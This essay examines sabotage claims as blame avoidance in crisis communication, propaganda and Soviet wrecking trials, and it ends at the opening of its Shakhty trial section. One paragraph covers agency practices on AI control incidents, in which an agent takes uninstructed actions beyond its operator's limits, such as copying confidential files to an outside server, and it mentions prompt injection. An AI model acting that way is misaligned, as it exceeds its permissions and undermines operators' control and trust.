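# Blaming Saboteurs for One's Own Failures: Sabotage Claims as Blame Avoidance, from Soviet Wrecking Trials to AI Incidents

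## Sabotage stories and blame avoidance: the basic notions

A sabotage story is a public claim in which the body that ran a failed system, such as a ministry, an army or a company, blames the failure on a hostile person, group or state. The system may be anything from a coal mine to a website. Soviet prosecutors told such a story in the Shakhty trial of 1928, where they charged mining engineers with wrecking (the Soviet crime of deliberately damaging the economy). Union Carbide told one after the 1984 gas leak at its pesticide plant in Bhopal. As used here, a sabotage story may be true, mistaken or invented. People use much the same words in each case, so the wording alone rarely shows which it is.

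A sabotage story differs from other accusations in who makes it. If a warship sinks and a newspaper suspects foreign agents, the newspaper has no stake in the ship's upkeep. The navy is responsible for the ammunition stores, the crew and the orders, so its own standing depends on whether an enemy sank the ship. The other basic notion, blame avoidance, means acting to reduce the blame one will bear for a bad outcome rather than to prevent the outcome. For example, a plant manager might get a contractor to sign for the condition of a corroded pipe instead of replacing it. This doesn't make a leak less likely, but it shifts the blame for one to the contractor.

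### Why officials fear blame more than they want credit

Much of the research on blame avoidance goes back to *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argued that politicians act mainly to escape blame for unpopular actions and only secondarily to win credit for popular ones. Weaver attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. For example, a transport minister gets very little credit for ten years without a rail collision, because passengers expect trains not to collide, but a single collision can end the minister's career. A minister who sees this will work harder to avoid blame for a collision than to make improvements that passengers would barely notice.

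Under this pressure, Weaver wrote, politicians keep dangerous subjects off the agenda, hand difficult decisions to others, back whatever position is popular and look for a scapegoat, a person or group to take blame that belongs at least partly to others. They also give up their own freedom to decide, even when it could have brought them considerable credit. This is hard to explain if politicians mainly want credit, so it is reasonable to treat fear of blame as a separate motive.

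Weaver was writing about politicians who face voters, so the argument needs an extension before it covers a Soviet mining trust or a chemical company. It seems to need only an audience that punishes losses more than it rewards gains, and a superior, a court or a regulator can be that audience as well as an electorate. Heinkelmann-Wild's *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (2021) starts from the premise that authoritarian governments seek to avoid blame just as democratic ones do. The political scientist Christopher Hood, who wrote *The Blame Game* (2010), a standard work on the subject, thought blame avoidance mattered to corporate managers too. According to Massey's review of the book, Hood finds it in modern public administration "wherever motive combines with opportunity", with the motive strongest among people who have a career to protect. These are reasons to expect the same behaviour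 in companies and dictatorships, but they do not test whether it occurs there.

Blame avoidance can also do some good. Massey reports Hood's observation that fear of blame stops people from bending safety rules. But blame avoidance is hard to prove in any particular case. Boerbaitz, in another review of *The Blame Game*, points out that one must either uncover what officials really wanted or guess it from the consequences of what they did. A minister who hands rail safety to an independent agency may want safer railways, distance from the next crash, or both. A company that announces sabotage may likewise be dodging blame, reporting a crime, or both.

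### Where the sabotage story fits

Hood sorts the methods of blame avoidance into three kinds, a scheme that Hinterleitner (2020), in *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, calls the most widely used of many. Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007), in *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, set the three out briefly, and a chemical plant will do as an illustration:

- Agency strategies change who is formally responsible. The owners hand maintenance to a contractor, and a leak becomes the contractor's leak.
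- Policy strategies change what the organisation does. Managers adopt a fixed checklist, so that after a leak they can say they followed procedure and used no judgement of their own.
- Presentational strategies change how people see the event, through excuses, justifications and spin.

Agency and policy strategies have to be in place before an accident if they are to deflect blame for it. A company cannot credibly shift blame for an explosion by handing maintenance to a contractor the next morning. Once the blame has started, officials have to rely largely on presentational strategies, such as the sabotage story. A spokesman can issue one within hours, without any change to the plant or the organisation chart.

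Following Hood and others, Hinterleitner argues that for blame to stick, critics must establish both that there was a loss and that the people in charge were responsible for it. When the people in charge blame sabotage, they admit the loss, such as a mine explosion that killed miners, but dispute that they were responsible.

Hood and colleagues arranged the presentational options as a staircase, which they expected officials to descend only as each step became untenable. At the top, officials deny that there is a problem. Lower down they admit the problem but deny responsibility, and at the bottom they admit both. In the middle stage, they may leave the question of responsibility open (by setting up an inquiry, say), claim that others are responsible, or admit limited responsibility. A sabotage story is a clear case of claiming that others are responsible. Hood and colleagues allow that some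 crises rule out the top step from the outset. A mine explosion is one such crisis, so the organisation that ran the mine starts in the middle. Blaming an enemy may then be close to the strongest defence it has left. If that fails, it can still admit limited responsibility by saying that attackers caused the explosion but its defences could have been better.

Hood and colleagues tested the staircase against two British failures in the grading of school-leaving exams, in Scotland in 2000 and in England in 2002. They classified officials' responses over about 100 days of coverage in half a dozen newspapers. In both cases, ministers took between two and three weeks to fully admit the problem and their responsibility. But the researchers describe the fit as loose, because officials did not start with simple denial and a new round of blame management began after resignations. They had also chosen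 failures that nobody could plausibly attribute to unforeseeable events alone, so their findings are of little use for understanding cases where an outside enemy is a believable culprit. The staircase also does not show that deflecting blame works. In the survey experiments in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

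### Truth and belief

Whether sabotage occurred and whether the person telling the story believes it did are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Either answer can be yes or no regardless of the other, so there are four possible cases.

| | The teller believes there was sabotage | The teller does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| There was sabotage | True report | Lie that happens to be true |
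| There was no sabotage | Honest misattribution | Invention |

Suppose a fire destroys a power station's control room, and the director announces that it was arson. If an arsonist did set the fire and the director believes so, the announcement is a true report.

Now suppose that old wiring overheated, but nobody knows this yet. The director remembers a threatening letter, and the guards have found a hole in the fence. The announcement is then an honest misattribution, a false sabotage story that its tellers believe. Blame avoidance can still play a part, because the director is accountable for the wiring but not for arsonists, and may have concluded a little sooner that it was sabotage for that reason.

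If the engineers have already reported the wiring fault and the director announces arson anyway, the story is an invention.

In the remaining case, the director is convinced that the wiring caused the fire but says "arson" to protect the station's reputation, and months later the police catch an arsonist who really did set it. Whether the director lied depends on the definition. One dictionary defines a lie as a false statement made with intent to deceive, which would mean the director did not lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* finds that definition too narrow because it requires the statement to be false. Under the definition it treats as the most common, to lie is to say what one believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it, so the director lied even though the statement happened to be true.

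This case limits what anyone should infer from the outcome of an investigation. Proof of arson supports the director's claim, but it doesn't show that the director was honest when making it. Likewise, exposure, the later public discovery that a sabotage story was false, doesn't show whether the tellers invented the story or believed it. Settling that requires evidence of what they knew and when, such as the engineers' report and the date the director received it.

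Some tellers don't fit neatly into one column. A director who has no idea what caused the fire, but says "arson" because it sounds better than "we don't know", belongs on the right of the table, although by the definition just given this is not quite a lie about the cause, because the director doesn't believe the statement to be false. Organisations are even harder to classify, because the engineers may know about the wiring while the spokesman sincerely believes in the arsonist. The classification then depends on whom one counts as the teller.

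### Neighbouring moves, and three kinds of culprit

Three other ways of handling a failure can be confused with the sabotage story. One is silence, or keeping a low profile, which Boerbaitz lists among Hood's presentational strategies. It may be the best of them when few people have noticed the failure. Someone who stays silent doesn't blame anyone else, but also makes no claim that an investigator could later disprove.

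Another way to avoid blame is to accuse a subordinate of carelessness. Massey quotes Hood as saying that front-line staff believe the people above them will want to put the blame on the individual. The subordinate may well be a scapegoat, but an accusation of negligence still leaves the failure inside the organisation. People will ask who trained the subordinate and why one slip could do so much damage. A sabotage story instead alleges intent, and so presents the organisation as a victim.

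A sabotage story differs from a staged attack (often called a false flag), in which people do or arrange the damage themselves so that they can blame an enemy. A staged attack takes planning and accomplices, and the intention comes before the damage. With a sabotage story, the failure comes first and somebody then has to explain it. Accusing a government of inventing a saboteur after an explosion is therefore a much smaller accusation than accusing it of causing the explosion, and evidence for the first does little to support the second.

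The accused may also be a foreign saboteur, a disloyal insider, or an insider said to serve a foreign power. A foreign saboteur acts for another state. The accuser usually cannot produce this person, and still has to explain how an outsider got in. A disloyal insider damages the organisation he works for out of a grudge, for money or from conviction. Union Carbide blamed such a worker for the Bhopal disaster. The accuser can question an insider and take him to court, but the insider can dispute the charge, and the organisation hired him. At Shakhty, prosecutors combined the two kinds by accusing engineers at home of serving interests abroad. This gives the accuser someone within reach to punish, along with a hostile power that no court can examine. Such an accusation consists of two claims, that this person did the damage and that a foreign power was behind it, and each needs its own evidence.

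### Trigger and enabling conditions

Even when an attack clearly took place, much can remain unexplained. In a hypothetical case, an intruder climbs the fence of a chemical plant one night and opens a valve. Some weeks earlier, the managers had switched off the gas alarms because they rang too often. Gas escapes for three hours, until the morning shift arrives and smells it. With working alarms, the night crew would have closed the valve in five minutes.

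The trigger is the event that set off the disaster, in this case the opening of the valve. The enabling conditions are the faults in design, upkeep or management that let the trigger become a disaster. Here they are the alarms that did not sound and perhaps a valve that anyone could turn by hand. Without the intruder, there would have been no leak that night. But a worn seal might have failed the following week, and the alarms still would not have sounded.

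A sabotage story is a claim about what triggered a failure. The managers of this plant can say "an intruder did it", believe it, and be right, yet still escape blame they deserve if nobody asks about the alarms. The intruder and the managers are both to blame, because the town would have been spared three hours of gas if either had acted differently.

The managers may also have a defense. If the intruder had cut the alarm cable on the way in, the alarms' failure to sound would have been part of the attack. And no plant can withstand every attacker, so a weakness that an attacker exploited isn't automatically the managers' fault. To judge whether it is, we need to know whether the weakness existed before the attack and what sort of attack a reasonably run plant should be able to survive, and a sabotage story alone doesn't establish either.

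One official definition of an AI incident now depends on who directed the AI system's actions. On 16 October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI", which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes to a recent executive order.) According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it, so the agencies treat an action as instructed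 if an outsider steered the agent, for example through a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads).

When an agent copies confidential files to an outside server, the event may be a control incident or an attack, depending on who, if anyone, told the agent to do it. A developer that blames a foreign power for the copying is also denying, in the agencies' terms, that its agent acted on its own. Either way, somebody gave the agent access to the files and a route to the server, and the developer is responsible for explaining those enabling conditions.

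## How naming an attacker reduces blame, and whether it works

According to attribution theory, a body of psychological research on how people explain events, people look for causes especially when something bad and unexpected happens, and their conclusions affect how they feel. For example, if a chemical plant catches fire and the neighbours hold the company responsible, they become angry and may turn against it. If they decide that the company was not responsible, they are more likely to sympathise with it and support it.

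Control and intent both affect that judgement. Suppose the first news reports say that a company's pump overheated and started a fire. Nobody wanted the fire, but the company chose the pump and decided how often to service it, so it seems to have had most of the control. The company then announces that an intruder started the fire. An intruder would have wanted the fire and chosen the time and place, so the company now seems to have had much less control, even though its pump, fence and sprinklers are the same. The neighbours can be angry with someone else, and some will start to think of the company as a fellow victim.

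However, people can blame an attacker without blaming the company any less. The neighbours can be furious with the intruder and still be angry with the company for leaving the gate unlocked. Naming an attacker helps the company only if the attacker's guilt makes the company's seem smaller. That probably depends on who the attacker is and what people expected the company to guard against.

### Coombs's three kinds of crisis

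The communication researcher Timothy Coombs built his situational crisis communication theory on this psychology. He advises managers to match what they say after a crisis to the amount of responsibility the public is likely to assign them, and he sorts crises into three clusters by that amount:

- In victim crises, people assign the organisation very little responsibility. These include natural disasters, false rumours, violence against staff at work, and malicious tampering by an outsider.
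- In accidental crises, people assign it slightly more. The typical case is a technical failure that nobody intended and that the organisation could hardly have controlled.
- In preventable crises, which Coombs has also called intentional, people assign it a great deal. These include deliberate misconduct, but also accidents that come from human error.

How Coombs would classify a toxic leak through an open valve depends on its cause. If a seal failed, the leak belongs in the accidental cluster. If an operator turned the wrong handle, it belongs in the preventable cluster, which also includes deliberate misconduct. If an outsider opened the valve to hurt the company, the company is a victim. A sabotage claim therefore helps a company most when its own staff made the mistake, because it would move the leak from the cluster with the most blame to the one with the least. A leak caused by an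 employee who opened the valve out of spite is harder to classify, because Coombs defines tampering as the act of an outsider.

Managers have some influence over which of these accounts the public adopts. For instance, they can stress that an outside force caused the damage or that nobody in the organisation meant any harm. But Coombs warns that such claims need solid evidence and may fail even with it. Most people learn about a crisis from the news media, so journalists usually decide which account the public hears. When people hear several, they choose the one from the source they find most credible.

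An organisation's past also limits how much it can gain by naming an attacker. If it has had a similar crisis before, or has a record of treating people badly, Coombs expects a victim crisis to threaten its reputation as much as an accidental crisis would threaten that of an organisation without this history. On this view, a company that reports its third break-in would get less sympathy than it got for the first, even if all three reports are true.

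Coombs recommends a full apology only for some crises. In his reading of the experiments, a full apology after an accident protects a reputation no better than an excuse combined with practical information and concern for the victims, and it costs more. An overgenerous response can also make people suspect the crisis is worse than they had thought. Managers who follow this advice will apologise for a preventable crisis but not for an attack, so they have a large stake in which of the two they say they are facing.

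### Benoit's list of defences

*Image Repair Discourse and Crisis Communication* (Benoit, 1997) starts from the accusation instead of the type of crisis. Like Hinterleitner's account, it divides blame into two parts, here an offensive act and responsibility for it. The audience's beliefs about both matter more than the facts, so an innocent company may need a defence as much as a guilty one. Benoit sorts the possible defences into five groups.

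| Defence | Variants | What the owners of a burned plant might say |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Simple denial; shifting the blame | "An intruder started the fire." |
| Evading responsibility | Provocation; lack of information or control; accident; good intentions | "Nobody had told us that the pump was faulty." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Stressing good traits; minimising the harm; distinguishing the act from worse ones; appealing to higher aims; attacking the accuser; compensation | "The smoke did very little damage." |
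| Corrective action | Repairing the damage; preventing a repeat | "We are replacing this pump at all our plants." |
| Mortification | Confessing and asking forgiveness | "This was our fault, and we apologise." |

A sabotage story shifts the blame, which Benoit counts as a form of denial. It often also includes a claim from the second row, that no reasonable company could have stopped such a skilled attacker. One of these claims can be false while the other is true. For example, the police may confirm that there was an intruder, and the fire inspectors may then find that the gate had been unlocked for a month.

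Benoit thinks that shifting the blame sometimes works but can't be relied on. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon tried to blame the captain. But Exxon had hired him and given him the ship, so it would have shared the responsibility even if he was at fault. Blame is easier to shift to an outsider with no tie to the company. Seven people in the Chicago area died in 1982 after someone put cyanide into capsules of Johnson & Johnson's painkiller Tylenol. In Benoit's judgement, the company succeeded in shifting the blame to an unknown and presumably insane poisoner.

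Even so, Tylenol's share of the market for pain relief fell from 37% to about 7% within days of the poisonings, according to a textbook from UEN Pressbooks, which adds that blaming a random act of terrorism would not have been enough. Much of that fall was presumably due to fear of poison rather than anger at the company. Johnson & Johnson recalled every bottle from the shops, introduced tamper-resistant packaging, and gave up capsules altogether after a second incident. The last two steps dealt with an enabling condition, a capsule that a stranger could open and refill unnoticed. Nobody can tell from this one case how much of the recovery came from blaming the poisoner and how much from the new packaging.

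Benoit advises a company at fault to admit it immediately, unless avoiding lawsuits matters more to it than its image. An organisation that falsely denies responsibility risks serious damage to its credibility if the truth comes out.

### When a sabotage story pays

A simple model can weigh that risk against the gain. Let A be the cost of admitting fault, V the cost if people believe the sabotage story, and E the cost if someone exposes it as false. Each can include lost sales, damages, resignations and lost trust, all in the same units. Let p be the chance of exposure. An organisation that tells the story pays V with probability 1 − p and E with probability p, so its expected cost is

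(1 − p)V + pE = V + p(E − V).

The story pays when this is less than A, which means when

p < (A − V)/(E − V).

The numerator is the loss the organisation avoids if people believe the story, and the denominator is the extra loss if they find out that it was false. With invented values of A = 100, V = 40 and E = 180, the threshold is 60/140, or about 0.43. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, the expected loss from telling the story is 68, which is less than the 100 from admitting fault. If the chance is 0.6, the expected loss is 124, and the organisation would do better to admit fault.

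The model assumes that V is smaller than A and A is smaller than E. If a believed story harms the organisation as much as an admission would, perhaps because people despise an organisation that let an attacker in, the organisation has no reason to risk exposure. If exposure would do no more harm than an admission, the organisation has nothing to lose by trying the story first.

Someone who wants fewer false stories could raise the penalty for exposure (E) or lower the penalty for admission (A). Raising E by 40, from 180 to 220, reduces the threshold from 0.43 to 0.33, while lowering A by 40, from 100 to 60, reduces it to 0.14. For small changes, lowering A has the larger effect whatever the starting numbers, because taking one unit off A reduces the threshold by 1/(E − V), while adding one unit to E reduces it by roughly that amount multiplied by the threshold, which is less than one.

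Experiments by Miller and Reeves on accepting blame suggest that A may also be lower than officials fear. Timing seems to matter too, since a research summary from the Institute for Public Relations lists being the first to report a crisis among the practices that benefit an organisation. Managers who fear that an admission will end their careers may be overestimating A, which would make a sabotage story seem more attractive than it is.

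How much an organisation benefits from naming an attacker depends on which attacker it names. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reports that blaming a foreign government for a cyberattack can trigger the act-of-war exceptions in an insurance policy. Egan, a lawyer it quotes, was examining several clients' incidents with this in mind. A foreign intelligence service may be a better excuse for weak defences than a criminal gang, because it is a more impressive culprit, but a company that blames a foreign service may have to pay for the damage itself.

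### What the model leaves out

The model applies to someone weighing up whether to lie, but many people who claim sabotage are not doing that. A plant director who sincerely believes an arsonist started a fire sees hardly any risk of exposure. If faulty wiring was the real cause, the true chance of exposure might be 0.7, and the director will tell a story that a calculating liar would have avoided. If there really was an arsonist, the story benefits the director even more, because investigators are unlikely to disprove it. So a sabotage story isn't necessarily false just because an organisation stands to gain from it.

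The model also treats an organisation as one person with one set of potential losses. Suppose that an admission would lose the head of maintenance his job but bring the company only a modest fine, while exposure two years later would cost the shareholders a fortune. Claiming sabotage is then a good bet for the head of maintenance but a bad one for the shareholders, so the company's choice depends heavily on who drafts the press release. Internal divisions also affect p. Every engineer who has seen the wiring report could leak it, and an engineer whom the company has blamed in private has a reason to do so.

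Officials who expect to leave office have even less to fear from exposure. Suppose a minister has an even chance of still being in office when the truth comes out, and exposure after leaving does the minister no extra harm. The minister's chance of suffering from exposure is then half of p, so with the numbers above, the threshold doubles to about 0.86. If the chance of still being in office is below about 0.43, the minister can expect to gain from the story even when exposure is certain, though exposure will still harm the ministry.

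An organisation can also say that it doesn't know the cause yet, which lets it either admit fault or claim sabotage later. But the lack of an explanation leaves a gap, and "if you don't fill that gap, somebody else will," Callow, a communications consultant, told Channel Dive.

People may also disbelieve the story even if nobody ever disproves it. Suppose this has a 30% chance of happening and does as much damage as an admission. The expected loss from telling the story becomes 0.3 × 100 + (0.7 − p) × 40 + p × 180, or 58 + 140p, so the story is better than an admission only if p is below 0.30, rather than 0.43. If disbelief were common enough, the story would hardly ever be better than admitting the failure, so it matters how audiences respond.

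### Experiments on companies

Many researchers have tested Coombs's theory by describing a real or invented crisis to people and asking what they think of the organisation. *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation* (Ma and Zhan, 2016) combined 35 investigations from 24 studies published between January 1990 and March 2015. The more responsibility people attributed to an organisation, the worse they rated its reputation, with an average correlation of −0.54. Response strategies, meaning what the organisation said and did afterwards, had an average correlation with reputation of only 0.23. Squaring these correlations suggests that attributed responsibility goes with roughly 29% of the variation in reputation, and response strategies with roughly 5%.

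The −0.54 correlation suggests that people should think better of a company if a sabotage story really convinces them that someone else was responsible. The 0.23 suggests that companies can't change their reputations much by choosing their words. Neither figure measures the effect of blaming a saboteur. The 0.23 covers many kinds of response, and the −0.54 may partly reflect reverse causation, because people who already dislike a company are probably quicker to hold it responsible. Ma and Zhan also found that both correlations varied with the crisis that researchers chose to describe.

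*Prescribing versus describing* reports an experiment comparing Benoit's five groups of defences, in which consumers read different company responses to the same crisis over a harmful product. The response that reduced the offensiveness of the event consistently produced better opinions of the company than the other four, which included denial and evasion of responsibility. This is some evidence against the effectiveness of sabotage claims, but denial also includes responses that name no culprit, and those leave people wondering who was at fault.

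It is also unclear how much statements alone can do. Page (2018), in *Measuring a World in Crisis*, observes that research on repairing reputations concentrates on symbolic strategies, and proposes substantial revisions to that research. Johnson & Johnson's recall and new packaging were more than symbolic, and the effect of such changes is hard to reproduce in an experiment where people read a few paragraphs about a company.

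### Data breaches

Data breaches are a useful case because there is usually a real criminal. If blame depended only on intent, people would treat a hacked company much like a shopkeeper after a burglary. In *Ascribing responsibility for online security and data breaches*, Carre, Curtis and Jones (2018) measured how much people trusted a company after a breach and whom they considered responsible for keeping data safe. Participants held companies more responsible than individuals, and held companies even more responsible after a breach.

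Adam Marrè, head of information security at the security firm Arctic Wolf, made the same complaint to Assured Intelligence (2024). He said that nobody blames a burgled business that had locks, and perhaps an alarm and cameras, but a company that has spent millions on online security is considered at fault as soon as hackers succeed. James Scobey, who has the same job at Keeper Security, argued that even a malicious attack succeeds only if controls fail, which implies that the victim bears some responsibility. Both firms sell security, so they have an interest in persuading companies that they will be blamed for a breach. Still, the contrast with burglary seems right, and it fits what Carre and colleagues found.

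A likely explanation is that people regard keeping hackers out as part of an organisation's job. A bank that holds millions of customer records has more or less promised to protect them from thieves, so when it says that thieves took them, it is admitting that it broke the promise. In 1982, by contrast, few people expected a drug company to protect its capsules from a poisoner in a shop. If this explanation is correct, blaming an attacker works only when people didn't expect the organisation to withstand that kind of attack. The excuse would also become less effective over time, because people expect better defences after each well-known attack.

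*Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (2024), which examines a few breaches in Finland, points the same way. The organisations that handled them well communicated early, took responsibility, apologised and notified the authorities. Those that handled them badly did more or less the opposite, which included shifting the blame and presenting themselves as victims. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of blame-shifting from everything else those organisations did. For example, an organisation with poor security might be more tempted to present itself as a victim and also more likely to lose its customers' trust whatever it said.

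Preparation may matter more than the choice of message. Diers-Lawson's *Building Crisis Capacity With Data Breaches* reports an experiment that varied the type of organisation and whether the risk of a breach was known beforehand. The findings favoured working on relationships with the public over relying on messages after the event. Prior knowledge can also undermine many sabotage stories, since a company that ignored a warning can't easily say that the attack was beyond its control.

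*Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time* used Facebook's notification of users in the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data, to compare actual victims with people who were not affected. The study collected data from 380 people in two waves. On several measures, the victims reacted more strongly at first. Blaming an attacker may therefore work less well on the people a breach has harmed than on the wider public.

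None of these studies compares a company that blames a foreign state or a criminal gang for a breach with one that admits the same breach and names nobody. They show that the public still blames a company when the attacker is real, but the public might have blamed it even more if it hadn't mentioned an attacker.

### Governments that blame foreign powers

There is more direct evidence on governments that blame foreigners for economic trouble. A government that accuses foreign powers of wrecking its currency admits the loss but denies responsibility for it, as a company does when it accuses an intruder. An economic crisis is not an ordinary sabotage case, though, because no single system fails at a known moment.

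Rozenas and Stukal (2019) studied economic news on Channel One, a Russian state television channel, using more than 300,000 news reports spanning 17 years. Rozenas explained in Stats and Stories' *How Autocrats Use Statistics* that they found no detectable evidence that the channel suppressed bad news, although they had expected to. The channel reported bad news and attributed it mostly to external causes, such as the world economy and the actions of foreign governments, especially the US government. It credited Vladimir Putin with 25% of the good economic news, while the share of bad news it attributed to him was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

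Rozenas's explanation is that people can check economic news for themselves. A viewer in a distant province may never learn of a protest in St Petersburg, but knows what food costs and whether the neighbours have work. He said state television did censor protests and corruption. This suggests that rulers blame outside forces mainly when they can't hide a failure, just as an organisation can't hide an explosion or a long computer outage. Channel One's coverage only partly resembles a sabotage story, though, because blaming the world economy doesn't accuse an enemy. The study's figures also cover only what the channel broadcast, so they can't show whether viewers believed it.

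Aytaç (2021) tested belief directly, in Turkey. The lira had lost about a third of its value against the dollar in 2018, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had blamed foreign powers, among others. In the summer of 2019, a nationally representative survey of 2,027 people included an experiment. Everyone read a reminder that the cost of living had risen sharply. One group read nothing more, and each of seven other groups also read a statement based on things Erdoğan and his allies had said. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, how responsible the government was for the rise and how much they approved of the way the government had handled it.

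| Statement | Speaker | Effect on the government's perceived responsibility | Effect on approval of its economic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers are manipulating the economy | Erdoğan | Lower | No clear change |
| Foreign powers are manipulating the economy | Nonpartisan experts | Lower | No clear change |
| The world economy is to blame | Erdoğan | No clear change | No clear change |
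| The Central Bank is to blame | Erdoğan | No clear change | No clear change |
| Security matters more than the economy | Erdoğan | No clear change | Higher |
| Security matters more, in a more conspiratorial version | Erdoğan | No clear change | Higher |
| Security matters more than the economy | Nonpartisan experts | No clear change | Higher |

Blaming foreign powers lowered the government's perceived responsibility by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is modest but noticeable for a few lines of text. Blaming the world economy did not lower it, as one would expect if a hostile actor makes a better excuse than an impersonal cause. Blaming the Central Bank did not reduce it either, possibly because respondents saw the bank as part of the government, much as Exxon's captain was part of Exxon.

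Yet the people who now held the government less responsible didn't approve of its policies any more than before. The drop in perceived responsibility occurred among the government's own supporters. Opposition supporters didn't respond to any of the statements, and independents responded only to the ones about security. Aytaç suggests that a ruler who has taken all power for himself finds it hard to claim that events were outside his control.

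The missing effect on approval is not conclusive. Erdoğan had been blaming foreigners for about a year, so many people in the comparison group had presumably heard the claim already, and reading it again might not add much. Each group had only about 250 people, so the study could have missed a small effect. But the statements about security, which changed the subject instead of blaming foreigners, did raise approval in groups of the same size. About 60% of the effect of Erdoğan's main security statement came from respondents attaching less importance to the cost of living.

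A government can divert attention from a failure for longer than most companies can. An army or a chemical firm can't easily do so in the week after a fatal explosion. Governments in economic trouble also have ways to reduce blame without naming a culprit. *How Incumbents Survive Economic Crises* describes an experiment with 2,400 citizens before Turkey's 2023 election, which tested messages that turned attention to social and cultural issues or stressed the opposition's incompetence. *Propaganda during Economic Crises* (Adiguzel, 2025) describes how pro-government media change the reference point against which people judge the economy, so that the same figures look less bad.

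Russian survey data also suggest that propaganda has limits. Rosenfeld's *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* examined how real economic fluctuations affect voters' perceptions and their support for the people in power. It matched more than 67,000 survey responses with regional growth and unemployment figures, according to PoliSciData's *How Russians Perceive Economic Crises*. People drew on what they saw around them despite the propaganda, and how they weighed the two depended partly on whether they thought the media were biased. The same should apply to a factory town where half the residents have worked with the pump that exploded, because they can compare the company's story with what they know.

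### Audiences that expect the story

Audiences may also discount a sabotage story because they know what the teller wants them to believe. The political scientist Andrew Little explains the logic in the Comparative Politics Newsletter (2018) with a standard model of persuasion. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver knows what the sender wants her to believe. If the sender would send the same message whatever the truth, the receiver learns nothing from it and should ignore it. Likewise, if everyone expects a company to claim sabotage after any explosion, the claim is no evidence of what caused a particular one.

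In Little's second version, the sender can exaggerate by degrees, but exaggerating carries some penalty. For example, a sender asked to rate a politician from 1 to 10 adds 3 points to his real opinion, and the receiver, who expects this, subtracts 3. The exaggeration persuades nobody, but the sender can't stop, because the receiver would also subtract 3 from an honest answer. Similarly, if companies hit by cyberattacks routinely describe their attackers as highly sophisticated, readers may learn to discount the description, and a company that truthfully reports a fairly skilled attacker may seem to have been breached by an unskilled one.

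The argument assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias and has no evidence except the message. A company can sometimes offer more evidence, such as a cut fence or an arrested suspect, which the receiver should not ignore. The message can also change how credible the receiver finds the sender. *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion*, by Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev, models citizens who are unsure about both a policy and the credibility of the media that defend it, and who revise both opinions at once. An implausible sabotage story could therefore leave people's view of the accident unchanged and make them trust the sender less next time, even if nobody ever exposed the story as false.

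One apparent counter-example is Russian opinion about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. A substantial majority of Russians followed their government in blaming Ukrainian forces, against a strong international consensus. Little advises caution in reading such surveys, because people have reasons to give the approved answer whether or not they believe it. When researchers in the United States paid people for correct answers to factual questions about politics, partisans disagreed substantially less. It is hard to say how many of the Russians who blamed Ukraine believed what they said.

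A leader may not need his audience to believe a sabotage claim. According to Little, authoritarian leaders can use extravagant lies to find out who is loyal, because a subordinate who repeats one in public shows that he will go along. If the leadership has already declared that enemies are sabotaging industry, a manager who blames an explosion at his plant on a worn-out pump both admits a fault and contradicts his superiors. His A is then very high, and he may do best to blame an enemy even if every worker at the plant knows about the pump.

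## Wrecking: industrial accidents as crimes in the Soviet Union

Soviet criminal law supported managers who blamed failures on enemies. From 1928, prosecutors treated mine explosions, missed targets and expensive designs as wrecking, and courts passed death sentences for it. The state also owned the mines, investigated the accidents and controlled the newspapers, so its leaders had far less reason to fear exposure than a company's leaders would.

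### What Article 58-7 punished

Article 58 of the Russian republic's penal code dealt with counter-revolutionary crimes. Its paragraph 7 covered wrecking, which meant undermining state industry, transport, credit or the currency for a counter-revolutionary purpose, either by misusing a state institution or by obstructing its normal work. Russian Life (2022) describes the core of the offence as "Obstruction of the Normal Activities of State Institutions and Enterprises". According to JDoc (2024), the penalty was death, or confiscation of property and loss of citizenship. If there were mitigating circumstances, the court could instead impose at least three years in prison.

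Article 65 of the 1922 criminal code, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *First Soviet Criminal Code*, punished people who organised the destruction of railways, telegraphs, aqueducts, depots and other structures by explosion, fire or any other means. To use it, a prosecutor needed something that somebody had damaged, whereas a bad budget could be enough under Article 58-7.

Intent distinguished wrecking from an honest mistake, and physical evidence rarely reveals intent. A flooded gallery looks the same whether the engineer misjudged the pumps or wanted the mine to flood. Investigators therefore had to establish the engineer's intent, and the easiest way was to get a confession. JDoc lists confessions extracted under pressure among the typical features of wrecking cases.

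In practice, officials often inferred the purpose of an act from the harm it did. *From Inzhener to ITR* (Vidumsky, 2011), a thesis on Soviet engineers, quotes John Scott, an American welder who worked in the steel city of Magnitogorsk in the 1930s. Scott wrote that wrecking meant any action the authorities considered harmful to the economy, and that after 1931 they treated every fatal accident as wrecking. Even indifference to Party directives could count as wrecking. Vidumsky concludes that the state did not clearly distinguish between incompetence, negligence and sabotage.

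### The Shakhty trial, 1928

In the 1920s the Soviet Union still depended on engineers who had trained under the tsar, whom communists called "bourgeois specialists". The whole profession numbered only about 18,000 in 1928, according to Vidumsky. The Party put loyal communists, the "red directors", in charge of most factories, but few of them understood the machinery, so the specialists went on making the technical decisions. Many workers resented the specialists' high pay. The specialists tended to oppose the rapid industrialisation that Stalin wanted.

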